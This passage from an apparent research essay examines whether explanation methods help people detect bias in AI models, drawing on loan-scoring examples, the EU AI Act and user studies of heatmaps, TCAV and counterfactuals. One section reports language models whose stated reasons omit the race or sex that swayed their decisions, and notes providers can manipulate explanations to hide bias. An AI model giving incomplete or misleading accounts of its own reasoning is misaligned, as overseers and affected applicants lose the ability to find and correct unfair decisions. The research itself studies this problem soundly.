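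The distinction comes from Paola Lopez, who applied it to an algorithm of the Austrian employment service. The algorithm predicted job seekers' chances of finding work, and the service gave support only to those with medium chances, between 25% and 66%. Being a woman lowered the score. Women's chances were lower on average, so the data were accurate in this respect. But using the scores to decide who got support could make the inequality worse.

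Accurate records of an unjust society are a difficult case for the data-set reading. They meet the requirement that data be accurate but not the requirement that data be free of the effects of past injustice, and Deck and colleagues include such records among the flaws that data fairness should address. Somebody has to decide which requirement to apply, and inspecting the data will not settle the choice. Fahimi and colleagues also admit that their distinction is hard to maintain. One could say that the hiring model, too, accurately reflects an industry dominated by men.

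The bank's letter shows how much detection depends on the reader. Someone who knows about the gap in property ownership can recognise the missing real estate loan as a possible proxy for sex, while someone who doesn't will see an ordinary fact about the customer's finances. The data, the model and the explanation are the same for both readers. If "bias detection" described the data, it would make no sense to say that one reader managed it and the other did not. Since the letters are fictional, they are not evidence of how many real customers would notice.

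### Changing only the explanation

We can test the two readings against each other by holding the data and the model fixed. Suppose again that two groups of loan officers see the same predictions and only one group also sees attributions. If the officers with attributions are right more often about whether the model is biased, detection has improved. The data and the model haven't changed, so the improvement must be in the officers.

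Conversely, if the bank repaired its data and its model without telling anyone, the officers would be no better at detecting bias than before.

A defender of the data-set reading might reply that the officers simply learned something about the data from the attributions. Perhaps they did, but then an explanation has changed what people know, which is what a desired outcome is under the user reading.

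If the two groups did equally well, we would conclude that these attributions did not help these officers detect this bias, not that bias detection was a property of the data. Similarly, an unsuccessful language course does not show that fluency is a property of textbooks. So the meaning of "bias detection" does not depend on how such experiments turn out, although the value of explanations does. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on both spurious cues and unfair treatment of groups.

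### A property of the method

Bias detection could also describe the tools, rather than the data or the users. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) sorts the goals people have for explainable AI by their target, meaning what would have to change to achieve them: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved, or institutions. Its main example of a goal that targets the system is fairness, because making a model fairer requires changing its design or training. The article warns against trying to fix a biased system only by changing how it is explained.

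The article is less clear about bias detection. Its glossary entry for "detecting bias" says that explainable AI should help to identify biases in data, representations or decision rules. The large table that assigns each goal to its targets has no row for detecting bias. But in a worked example about legal audits, the article lists it as a property of explanation methods, along with faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model really works), and includes it among the properties that we can already define formally and evaluate.

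On this reading, a method such as SHAP detects bias if it produces different output for a biased model and an unbiased one. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) describes an ideal method, which would identify the causes of a bias, such as gender or the background of a picture, and its degree, such as a ten per cent difference in accuracy. Researchers could then compare that degree with what they were willing to tolerate.

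Testing whether a method's output differs between biased and unbiased models is useful, and it is cheaper than an experiment with people. If the output is the same for both, nobody could use it to tell the models apart. Methods also differ in what they can reveal. Fahimi and colleagues point out that SHAP can show that a model relied on gender but not how the data encode it, whereas a counterfactual explanation might reveal that the only alternative to "female" is "male".

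But a method can pass the test without helping users detect bias. For example, if "attended a women's college" comes sixth in a list of eleven features and busy loan officers read only the top three, they will miss the bias even though the method revealed it. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* requires that a trained expert be able to interpret the results, and that the results not create new biases in the expert's mind. These requirements cannot be checked without an expert. A method's capacity to reveal bias is therefore best treated as a precondition for detection by users, and given its own name.

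The same goes for the row in Löfström and colleagues' table that merges bias detection with fairness. A bank could have a fair model and loan officers who would not notice an unfair one. If the bank reported a high score for "bias detection" because the model's predictions were unbiased, it would overstate how well its staff could protect customers if the model changed.

### Two duties in the EU AI Act

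European law requires both sound data and capable users, in separate articles. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine this data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

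Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. As Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, they should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it when necessary. They should also be aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The Act calls this tendency "automation bias", the only kind of bias that Article 14 mentions.

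The law refers to detecting bias in its rules on data and to ability in its rules on overseers. This wording does not necessarily favour the data-set reading, because Article 10 also requires people to look for biases in the data, a different task from the loan officer's. A model from a provider that has fully complied with Article 10 can still make unequal errors, as the parental-leave example shows. If the bank buys such a model, the loan officer would need to notice that its errors are unequal before she had any reason to use her powers under Article 14.

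Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness*, hold that as well as detecting such outputs, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, control over her own actions, and suitable intentions. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because the person lacks control over the system.

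### How to measure the ability

If bias detection is an ability, we should be able to measure how much of it someone has. Counting how often they recognise a biased model isn't enough, because someone who calls every model biased will never miss one. To find out whether people can tell the difference, an experimenter also has to show them unbiased models and know which models are biased, usually by planting the bias.

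There are then two rates to work out. A hit is a biased model that the user calls biased, and a false alarm is an unbiased model that the user calls biased:

> hit rate (H) = biased models called biased ÷ all biased models
>
> false alarm rate (F) = unbiased models called biased ÷ all unbiased models

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work for mistakes, and the same formulas work for bias:

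> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. If someone calls a model biased equally often whether or not it is, d′ is 0. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before calling a model biased. It is negative for people who readily call models biased.

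Suppose loan officers judge 100 biased and 100 unbiased models, first without explanations and then, with a new set of models, with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 75% |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| c | −0.26 | −0.86 |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 120 | 110 |

An experiment that used only biased models would show that explanations raised detection from 70% to 85%, even though the officers had become worse at telling biased models from unbiased ones. Detection rose because the explanations made the officers more suspicious of every model.

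Counting correct judgements would have exposed the problem here, but this does not always work. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people using two designs of AI assistance were about equally accurate. Those whose system gave them recommendations nevertheless required less evidence before deciding, and expertise did not protect them from the effect. (Writers on signal detection often call this kind of tendency "bias", as *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) does. When the users are themselves looking for bias, "criterion" is less confusing.)

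How suspicious the officers ought to be depends on how common biased models are and on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. If we leave out any rewards for correct answers and adapt it to bias, it becomes

> threshold = (share of models that are unbiased ÷ share that are biased) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

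The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence should be if the model is biased than if it isn't before officers speak up. If one model in ten is biased and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9, so officers should speak up only when the evidence is strong. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1. A bank where officers merely pass their suspicions on to an auditor might sensibly want a low threshold, even if it produces many false alarms. Explanations should improve d′ instead, because the bank can lower the threshold just by telling officers to be less cautious.

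In a small experiment, an officer may recognise every biased model she sees, which makes her hit rate 100% and z infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a hit and divide by one more than the number of models, so four hits out of four become 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. With so few models, the result depends heavily on this correction, so it is better to collect many judgements.

We can define an explanation as supporting bias detection, for a particular kind of bias and group of users, if those users have a higher d′ with the explanation than without it. The users judge the model itself, after seeing a number of its predictions.

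How well the definition works depends on which models are chosen. The unbiased ones should include a model that learned from skewed data but ignores the skew, and one that lists sex in its attributions but treats women and men alike. Otherwise participants could do well just by objecting to any mention of women. The biased ones should include a model whose predictions match prejudiced labels, so that participants can't detect every bias just by checking for errors. Experimenters should leave out cases like the real estate loan, where reasonable people disagree about whether the model is biased, or tell participants which standard to apply.

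It would also help to ask participants what they think the bias is. An officer who calls a model biased because she dislikes its treatment of pensioners has not detected its bias against women, even if her answer counts as a hit. Finally, experimenters should not rely on asking people how fair a model seems. According to Ma, few studies have used an objective measure of perceived fairness, such as whether people follow a model's recommendations even when these are unfair. Such a measure comes closer to showing what a loan officer would do. But she may follow an unfair recommendation because she didn't notice the bias or because she didn't mind it, so experimenters still need to ask her directly whether the model is biased.

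## What an explanation can and cannot show about bias

A loan officer can detect a bias from an explanation only if the model is biased, the explanation contains a trace of the bias, the trace is visible, and she reads it as a sign of bias. Researchers need experiments with people to study how she reads it, but they can study most of the other conditions by building biased and unbiased models and comparing their explanations. Such comparisons also reveal unbiased models whose explanations contain what looks like a trace of bias.

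### Protected features and proxies

Suppose the bank's model adds up points, and every woman loses 10 points for her sex. SHAP compares each applicant with the average applicant. If half the applicants are women, the average deduction is 5 points, so

> contribution of sex for a woman = −10 − (−5) = −5
>
> contribution of sex for a man = 0 − (−5) = +5

Any single attribution then shows that the model uses the protected feature's column and which way it shifts the prediction. This kind of trace is the easiest to find because it is labeled with the feature's name.

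Now suppose the bank deletes the column, and the retrained model instead deducts 10 points from graduates of women's colleges. If three in ten female applicants went to such a college, the average deduction over all applicants is 1.5 points. The graduates' attributions for "university" are −8.5. Everyone else's are +1.5, so university appears to count slightly in favour of the other seven in ten women. Women still score 3 points lower than men on average, but most of them would receive an explanation with no sign of this gap. Whether people recognise a proxy when it counts against someone is a separate question.

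An attribution that shows whether a model uses sex also doesn't establish whether its outcomes are unequal, because outcomes depend on who applies as well as on how the model calculates a score. A model that deducts 10 points from women could accept both sexes at the same rate if the women who apply have higher incomes, while a model that uses only income could accept far fewer women if they earn less.

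### Pooling explanations by group

One way to assess how a model treats a group is to average the explanations for individual members. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, which they treated as the favourable outcome. They used one data set from 1994 and two from 2023, one for California and one for Louisiana. For each data set, they generated explanations for 50 or 100 people per group and type of outcome, then compared the averages for women and men.

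Averaging contributions without their signs, as many global rankings do, can hide bias. In the points example, sex contributes −5 for women and +5 for men, so the average without signs is 5 for both. Papanikou and colleagues found this in the 1994 data. With signs ignored, sex seemed to matter about equally for women and men, while the signed averages showed that it pushed women towards the unfavourable prediction.

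They also retrained the models without the column for sex:

| Data | Gap in favourable predictions, men − women | Gap after deleting sex | Difference in sex's contribution, LIME | Difference in sex's contribution, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | 16.5 points | 15.2 points | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California, 2023 | 10.8 points | 6.4 points | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 25.6 points | 12.9 points | 0.216 | 0.194 |

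Papanikou and colleagues conclude that when outcomes are unequal, the explanations show similar signs of inequality. The LIME scores fit this conclusion, since they rank the three data sets in the same order as the original gaps. The SHAP scores don't fit it, because the 1994 data has by far the lowest score even though its gap is larger than California's.

The SHAP scores for sex may nevertheless be accurate. Deleting the column narrowed the gap by only 1.3 points in the 1994 data, compared with 4.4 in California and 12.7 in Louisiana, and the scores rise in the same order. In the 1994 data, most of the gap probably came from marital status and "relationship", a column with values such as "husband" and "wife". The contributions of both columns rose when sex was deleted. Three data sets can't confirm this reading, but they do show that it is risky to take a low score for sex as a sign of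 fairness. They also show that deleting a protected column sometimes helps a good deal, since it halved the gap in Louisiana.

Counterfactuals can be pooled too, by measuring how much each person would have to change to get the favourable prediction:

> burden = sum of the distances between each person and their counterfactual ÷ number of people

Among people with an unfavourable prediction in the 1994 data, the burden was 5.1 for women and 3.9 for men. Many of the women's counterfactuals changed their sex, which is useless as advice but very informative about the model. Papanikou and colleagues describe the larger burden on women as consistent, but they found a larger burden on men (3.6 against 3.2) among people in Louisiana whom the model wrongly predicted to be low earners.

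Every model in the study produced unequal outcomes, so the results don't show how often pooled explanations would make a fair model look biased. Pooling explanations by sex also requires the same group labels as an audit, so it is more useful after an audit has found a gap, to suggest which features contribute to it.

### Estimating the size of a bias

*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* describes an ideal method that would show how large a bias is, but its own experiment suggests that two popular methods do this badly. Tong and Kagal trained five models to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, varying the share of men among the doctors and reversing it among the nurses. For each model, they examined 200 heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the prediction, and counted those that highlighted gendered features such as the face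 or hair instead of, say, a stethoscope.

They also tried TCAV, a concept-based method that measures how often a concept such as "man" pushes the model towards a given class. A large difference between the scores for "man" and "woman" suggests a bias.

| Men : women among the doctors | Gap in accuracy between the sexes | Heatmaps pointing to gendered features | Difference in concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
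| 1 : 0 | 19.4 points | 19% | 44.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 3.7 points | 20% | 37.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 2.0 points | 16% | 6.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 9.2 points | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0 : 1 | 25.9 points | 19% | 34.5 |

The heatmaps barely help identify the models with large accuracy gaps. The gap varies about tenfold across the models, but the share of suspicious heatmaps stays between 16% and 20%, and chance alone could produce differences that small with 200 heatmaps per model. Someone who saw only the balanced model's heatmaps would find that one in six highlighted a face or hair, and might well call the model biased.

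The concept scores do separate the balanced model from the others, but they say little about degree. The model with a gap of 3.7 points scores higher than the one with a gap of 25.9. (The gap of 2.0 for the balanced model looks like a slip. The accuracies that Tong and Kagal report give 4.0 if we average them as for the other four models, and the concept scores then look worse still, since two models with nearly equal gaps get 6.5 and 37.5.)

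Tong and Kagal got somewhat better results from a measure that counted how often a suspicious heatmap accompanied a wrong prediction and compared the results for men and women. But that requires knowing the right answers and the sex of everyone pictured, and they concluded that labelling the pictures and auditing the model would work better. The experiment is small and used an old type of network. Its most useful lesson is that a count of suspicious explanations means little without a count from an unbiased model for comparison. A bank is unlikely to have an unbiased model to compare against, since it would already be using that model if it did.

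### Traces that people may not be able to see

Explanations may contain more information than a person can get out of them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, measured this for spurious cues by putting a computer in the user's place. The score works like this:

1. Choose a cue, such as a small square in the corner of a picture, and add it to the training pictures of one class.
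2. Train 100 models that rely on the cue and 100 that don't.
3. Generate explanations from 70 models of each sort, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model relies on the cue.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each sort, using new pictures.

> Explainer Divergence Score = correct classifications ÷ all classifications

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the explanations always reveal which model they came from. Cardozo and colleagues had wanted to use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a purer measure, which is 0 bits if the two sets of explanations are indistinguishable and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. A perfect classifier's average loss would be 1 minus this divergence. Real classifiers are seldom good enough for the equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues settled for accuracy.

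The experiments used three cues (a square, a stripe and faint noise over the whole picture) on two collections of simple shapes. The classifier scored about 0.5 on explanations made of pure noise, which served as a check. On coloured three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored between 0.99 and 1.00. On flat shapes they scored 0.72 to 0.83, and explanations that point to influential training pictures did better, at 0.80 to 0.89. Explanations in terms of concepts scored lowest overall, between 0.57 and 0.74.

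The classifier could detect a model's reliance on a cue even from heatmaps for pictures that had nothing to do with the cue. For example, if the cue was a stripe that went with cubes, the classifier could almost always detect whether the model relied on stripes from the heatmap for a ball in a picture without a stripe. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal this to a person. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about spurious cues in a form people can't perceive.

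The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for toy pictures. The second half is their own judgement, since they didn't show the heatmaps to participants. Other researchers have tested whether people notice spurious cues. The classifier also had a large advantage over any user. It had learned from the explanations of 140 models, with the right answers attached, and all the biased models relied on the same cue it would be tested on, whereas a loan officer has one model and no answers to learn from. The score therefore measures whether a method's output contains evidence of bias, which is necessary but not sufficient for users to detect it.

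### False traces

An attribution can also give weight to a feature that has no bearing on the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with two variables. Let Y be what the model should predict, and let X₂ be something unrelated to Y that has contaminated a useful measurement, X₁:

> X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model adds X₁ and X₂, because their sum is Y. It gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, although X₂ on its own carries no information about Y. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another variable. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, blood pressure predicts a disease and age does not, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to adjust the reading for the patient's age.

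At our bank, suppose women and men are equally reliable borrowers, but a credit agency marks every woman 10 points too low. The model learns to add the points back:

| Applicant of average reliability (60) | Agency's score (X₁) | Correction for sex (X₂) | Model's output | SHAP: agency's score | SHAP: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 50 | 10 | 60 | −5 | +5 |
| Man | 60 | 0 | 60 | +5 | −5 |

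As with the correction for parental leave, the model uses sex to treat equally reliable women and men alike, but a loan officer who saw these attributions could easily conclude that the model is biased against men.

The attribution is arithmetically accurate, since the model does add points for being a woman. Haufe and colleagues object to what people infer from it. Judging a model by its important features requires assuming that those features are statistically associated with the outcome, and they cite proofs that SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and several other popular methods don't guarantee this. Showing the model's formula wouldn't help either, because the same formula would mean something different if the agency's scores were sound.

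The usual test of an attribution shows whether a feature matters to the model's calculation, but not whether it matters for a good reason or a bad one. Papanikou and colleagues tested their feature rankings by replacing the top features with average values and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. It fell steeply, and they took this as evidence that we can trust the rankings. But sex would pass a test of this kind at our bank, because the model gets worse without it.

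### What information about the training data adds

The loan officer could tell a correction from a prejudice only by knowing that the agency marks women down. That fact is about the data's origin, and no attribution contains it. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed explanations that describe the training data instead of the model's decisions. Users can open five categories of questions and answers: how the developers collected the data, which demographic groups it covers, what uses it is suitable for, what problems it may have, and general information.

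A description of the data would reveal several biases that cannot be read from an attribution. For example, the line "labels: decisions by loan staff, 1995–2010" would give a reader reason to worry about prejudiced labels. The description would also reveal a shortage of young borrowers, or a batch of defaulted loans that different clerks typed up.

However, a description of the data can't show what the model learned from it, so a reader who treats every skew as a bias will raise false alarms. A machine-learning expert whom Anik and Bunt interviewed feared this and predicted that people would complain about any system with a tab for "issues". The description also depends on developers knowing and admitting what is wrong with their data. For example, perhaps nobody at the bank noticed that the clerks used a different date format.

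Information about data and information about decisions work best together. If a description says that women's agency scores are too low, and an attribution shows points added for being a woman, a reader with both can see that the added points may correct for the low scores. Anik and Bunt studied how descriptions of data affected people's trust and their sense of a system's fairness, in interviews with 17 people and then a study with 27. Their work therefore provides no evidence on whether readers can tell a biased model from an unbiased one.

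### Explanations that hide a bias

A bank with a biased model may prefer uninformative explanations, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Haufe and colleagues point out that different methods often disagree about the same prediction, so a provider can pick whichever explanation suits it. Other researchers have shown that a provider can also manipulate popular methods to produce almost any explanation it likes. Papanikou and colleagues cite demonstrations for SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

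According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the risk of making an unfair model look fair is built into every method that explains a finished model from outside, and is not limited to rare attacks. The paper also holds that such methods cannot reliably certify a model's fairness when they have access only to its inputs and outputs. The claim about certification seems right. These explanations simplify the model, and several simplifications may fit it about equally well. Some of them will leave out the bias, even if no one intends to hide it.

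If the bank's own explanation shows sex counting against women, that is therefore worth investigating, even though it may be a false sign of bias, but we learn very little if the explanation shows no such effect. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reaches a similar conclusion about European discrimination law. The law concerns equal outcomes, which explanation methods aren't designed to show, so they cannot demonstrate that discrimination is absent. A regulator could make bias harder to conceal by choosing the explanation method and the cases herself, but she would still need to compare outcomes.

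### The written reasons of language models

A language model can omit a bias from the reasons it gives for its decisions even when no one designed it to. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not influence it. Studies that compare stated reasons with measured bias have mostly found omissions, as in the loan decisions where Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cited religion.

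In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate kept gaps between groups close to zero. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, first by keyword and then with another language model, and found none. They also found none when they looked more closely at the 63 résumés for which changing the signal had reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision.

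The information was still inside the models. In open models, Karvonen and Marks found the internal direction that separates Black from white names and moved the representation of every résumé to the midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

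*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found a similar split in a test unrelated to demographic bias. Researchers interfered with the computations of eight open models and asked the models to report it. The reports were no better than guesses, while simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity detected the same interference with accuracies of 95.8% and 75%. A model trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly, so training may correct this failure.

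*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's written explanations help to predict what it will do in other cases. But one of its examples shows that an explanation can omit information that affects the prediction, which should worry anyone looking for bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000. It gave her occupation as the main reason and didn't mention her race or marital status. When the researchers made her Black and divorced but kept her occupation the same, it reversed the prediction. Because they changed both features at once, we can't tell whether race, marital status or the combination was responsible.

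Models also differ in how much their responses mention. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one concept related to race appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. But a response can mention a feature without acknowledging that it influenced the decision. In loan decisions, Grok's responses would note an applicant's background and describe it as irrelevant, which may or may not have been true. Grok approved women 2.1 percentage points more often than men, and its responses did not usually cite sex as a reason.

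If reasons rarely name the bias, they might still give it away by their tone. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared five models' reasoning with their answers to questions designed to elicit stereotypes. Bias in the reasoning correlated with bias in the answers, but mostly at less than 0.6, so each often occurred without the other. (Another language model decided which reasoning counted as biased, which adds some error.)

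Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BiasTrace*, looked for subtler signs of bias in similar data. The best predictor of a stereotyped answer, ahead of openly stated assumptions about a group, was what they call overthinking, in which the model's reasoning repeatedly expresses doubt and returns to the same options. As with the heatmaps of Cardozo and colleagues, the bias leaves a trace, but a reader would probably take it for indecision.

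Sometimes the disparity is instead in the reasons, with almost none in the decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version had data on the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other had data on a mostly white neighbourhood nearby. The applicant's finances were the same in both. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of the New York applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% of the same applications with data on the mostly white neighbourhood.

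Another model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions almost equally often. Yet when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons for the minority neighbourhood, and the difference was significant in 12 of 15 comparisons by state and group. Longer lists matter to applicants, who have to deal with each reason before they reapply. Comparing refusal rates would have missed almost all of this difference, and so would reading refusals one at a time, because each list looks ordinary until it is compared with the list for the other version. Some of the difference may reflect income, because Agarwal and colleagues changed the neighbourhood's relative income along with its racial composition, and the two income figures could differ by up to 10%.

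## Whether explanations help users find spurious cues

Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could detect from a heatmap that a model relied on a spurious cue, even when the heatmap looked unremarkable to a person. Other researchers have shown explanations to people and asked them to judge the model. Usually they train an image model on doctored pictures so that it relies on a planted cue, then ask people questions they would answer differently if they had noticed the cue. Pictures are convenient because cues are easy to add. At our bank, the equivalent cue is the date format in the old loan records, and the question is whether a loan officer who reads explanations would notice that the model relies on it.

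### Rating a faulty model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds, and when shown skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it still predicted the matching animal 97% of the time. They then produced heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with an ideal heatmap that put all the weight on the background. On one version of this comparison, where 1 means identical, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the explanations did contain evidence of the cue.

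To find out whether people would use such evidence, they asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with a model's breed predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound and another relied on the backgrounds of the pictures.

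There were three kinds of heatmap. The simplest, Gradient, highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. SmoothGrad averages this over many noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. The median ratings were:

| Heatmap | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
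| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions and rely mainly on the predictions. Their results for another model, which had learned from mislabelled pictures, fit this conclusion. Participants firmly rejected the model, with median ratings of 1 to 2, and most cited its predictions as the reason.

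For the model that relied on backgrounds, the conclusion seems a little harsh. With two of the three heatmaps, the median was two points lower than for the sound model, and most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Many people apparently noticed something wrong but did not clearly reject the model, and some still recommended it. However, every participant saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of the difference the heatmaps caused. The question was also about selling the model, so someone who noticed a bias might still have considered the model good enough to sell.

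### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group without explanations and varied what people knew in advance. They planted three cues: a small text tag like those on hospital X-rays, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. To check that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures the model had put in other classes. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class that went with the cue, and sound only if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

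They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and again asked them whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores from the concept-based method TCAV, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or just the predictions.

The unwarned group is the real test of detection, because users who already suspect a cue hardly need an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. If she suspected the tag, she could paste it onto some X-rays and see whether the predictions changed, which is how the researchers themselves identified the faulty models. Similarly, anyone at our bank who suspected the date format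 could retype a few dates. Experiments with warned users show whether explanations can confirm a suspicion, which is useful, but not whether they help with the harder step of forming one.

The median ratings were:

| Shown to participants | Unwarned: sound model | Unwarned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
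| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the unwarned groups clearly rejected the faulty model. Among the warned groups, only the one with TCAV did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is effective when the user doesn't know about the cue.

Unwarned people who saw only predictions gave both the faulty model and the sound one a 4, while those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. These explanations may therefore have helped a little. Unwarned people who saw the influential training pictures gave both models a 3, so the pictures seem only to have made them more sceptical.

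The warning may have worked in the same way. With TCAV, it lowered the median by a point for both the faulty model and the sound one, so the gap between them stayed the same. The one group that rejected the faulty model may therefore have been more suspicious in general, rather than better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and an analysis of hits and false alarms would have been more informative.

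A separate comparison of the heatmaps, without participants, helps explain why people found the task difficult. For dog pictures with the tag, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled one that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model, depending on the method, and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound model, so someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model relied on it.

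For pictures without the tag, the heatmaps from faulty and sound models did differ. With three of the four methods, they were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks tested). But this difference helps only someone who can compare both models, and the engineer has just one. Blur was even harder to detect, as the heatmaps barely resembled the ideal one (0.13 to 0.35) even when the blur was present and the model relied on it.

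TCAV produced fewer false alarms, but it tests only the concepts someone supplies. If nobody thinks to test for the tag, TCAV's scores for other concepts look normal. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures and didn't work for stripes or blur.

### A baseline without explanations

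A user without explanations can still compare many pictures with the model's predictions. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that people discovered this way that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white faces. They tested whether explanations work better than this method.

Sixt and colleagues used pictures of two kinds of artificial animal built from blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The real difference is that a Peeky's legs are further in. They planted two biases in the pictures. Stretchies tended to be redder, especially when the position of their legs was ambiguous, so colour gave the model extra information. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks, but only when their legs already made their kind clear. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to its kind.

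A model may ignore a bias in its training data, so they altered one attribute at a time and counted how often the prediction flipped. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Changing the background didn't shift predictions in a consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

They recruited 240 people with academic degrees and gave each of them one of three displays:

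- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual display had rows in which one animal gradually changed until the model classified it differently.
- The concept display had rows of pictures with highlighted regions, which an algorithm had grouped into concepts without naming them.

Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model, and earned £0.40 for each correct answer. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, Sixt and colleagues had 192 participants left. Those given the baseline were right 80.8% of the time and those given counterfactuals 84.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those given concepts were right only 32.2% of the time.

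The results for individual attributes are more revealing if we convert them into the share of people who called each attribute relevant:

| Display | Colour (biased) | Shape (biased) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline grid | 59% | 93% | 4% | 30% |
| Counterfactuals | 82% | 90% | 21% | 29% |
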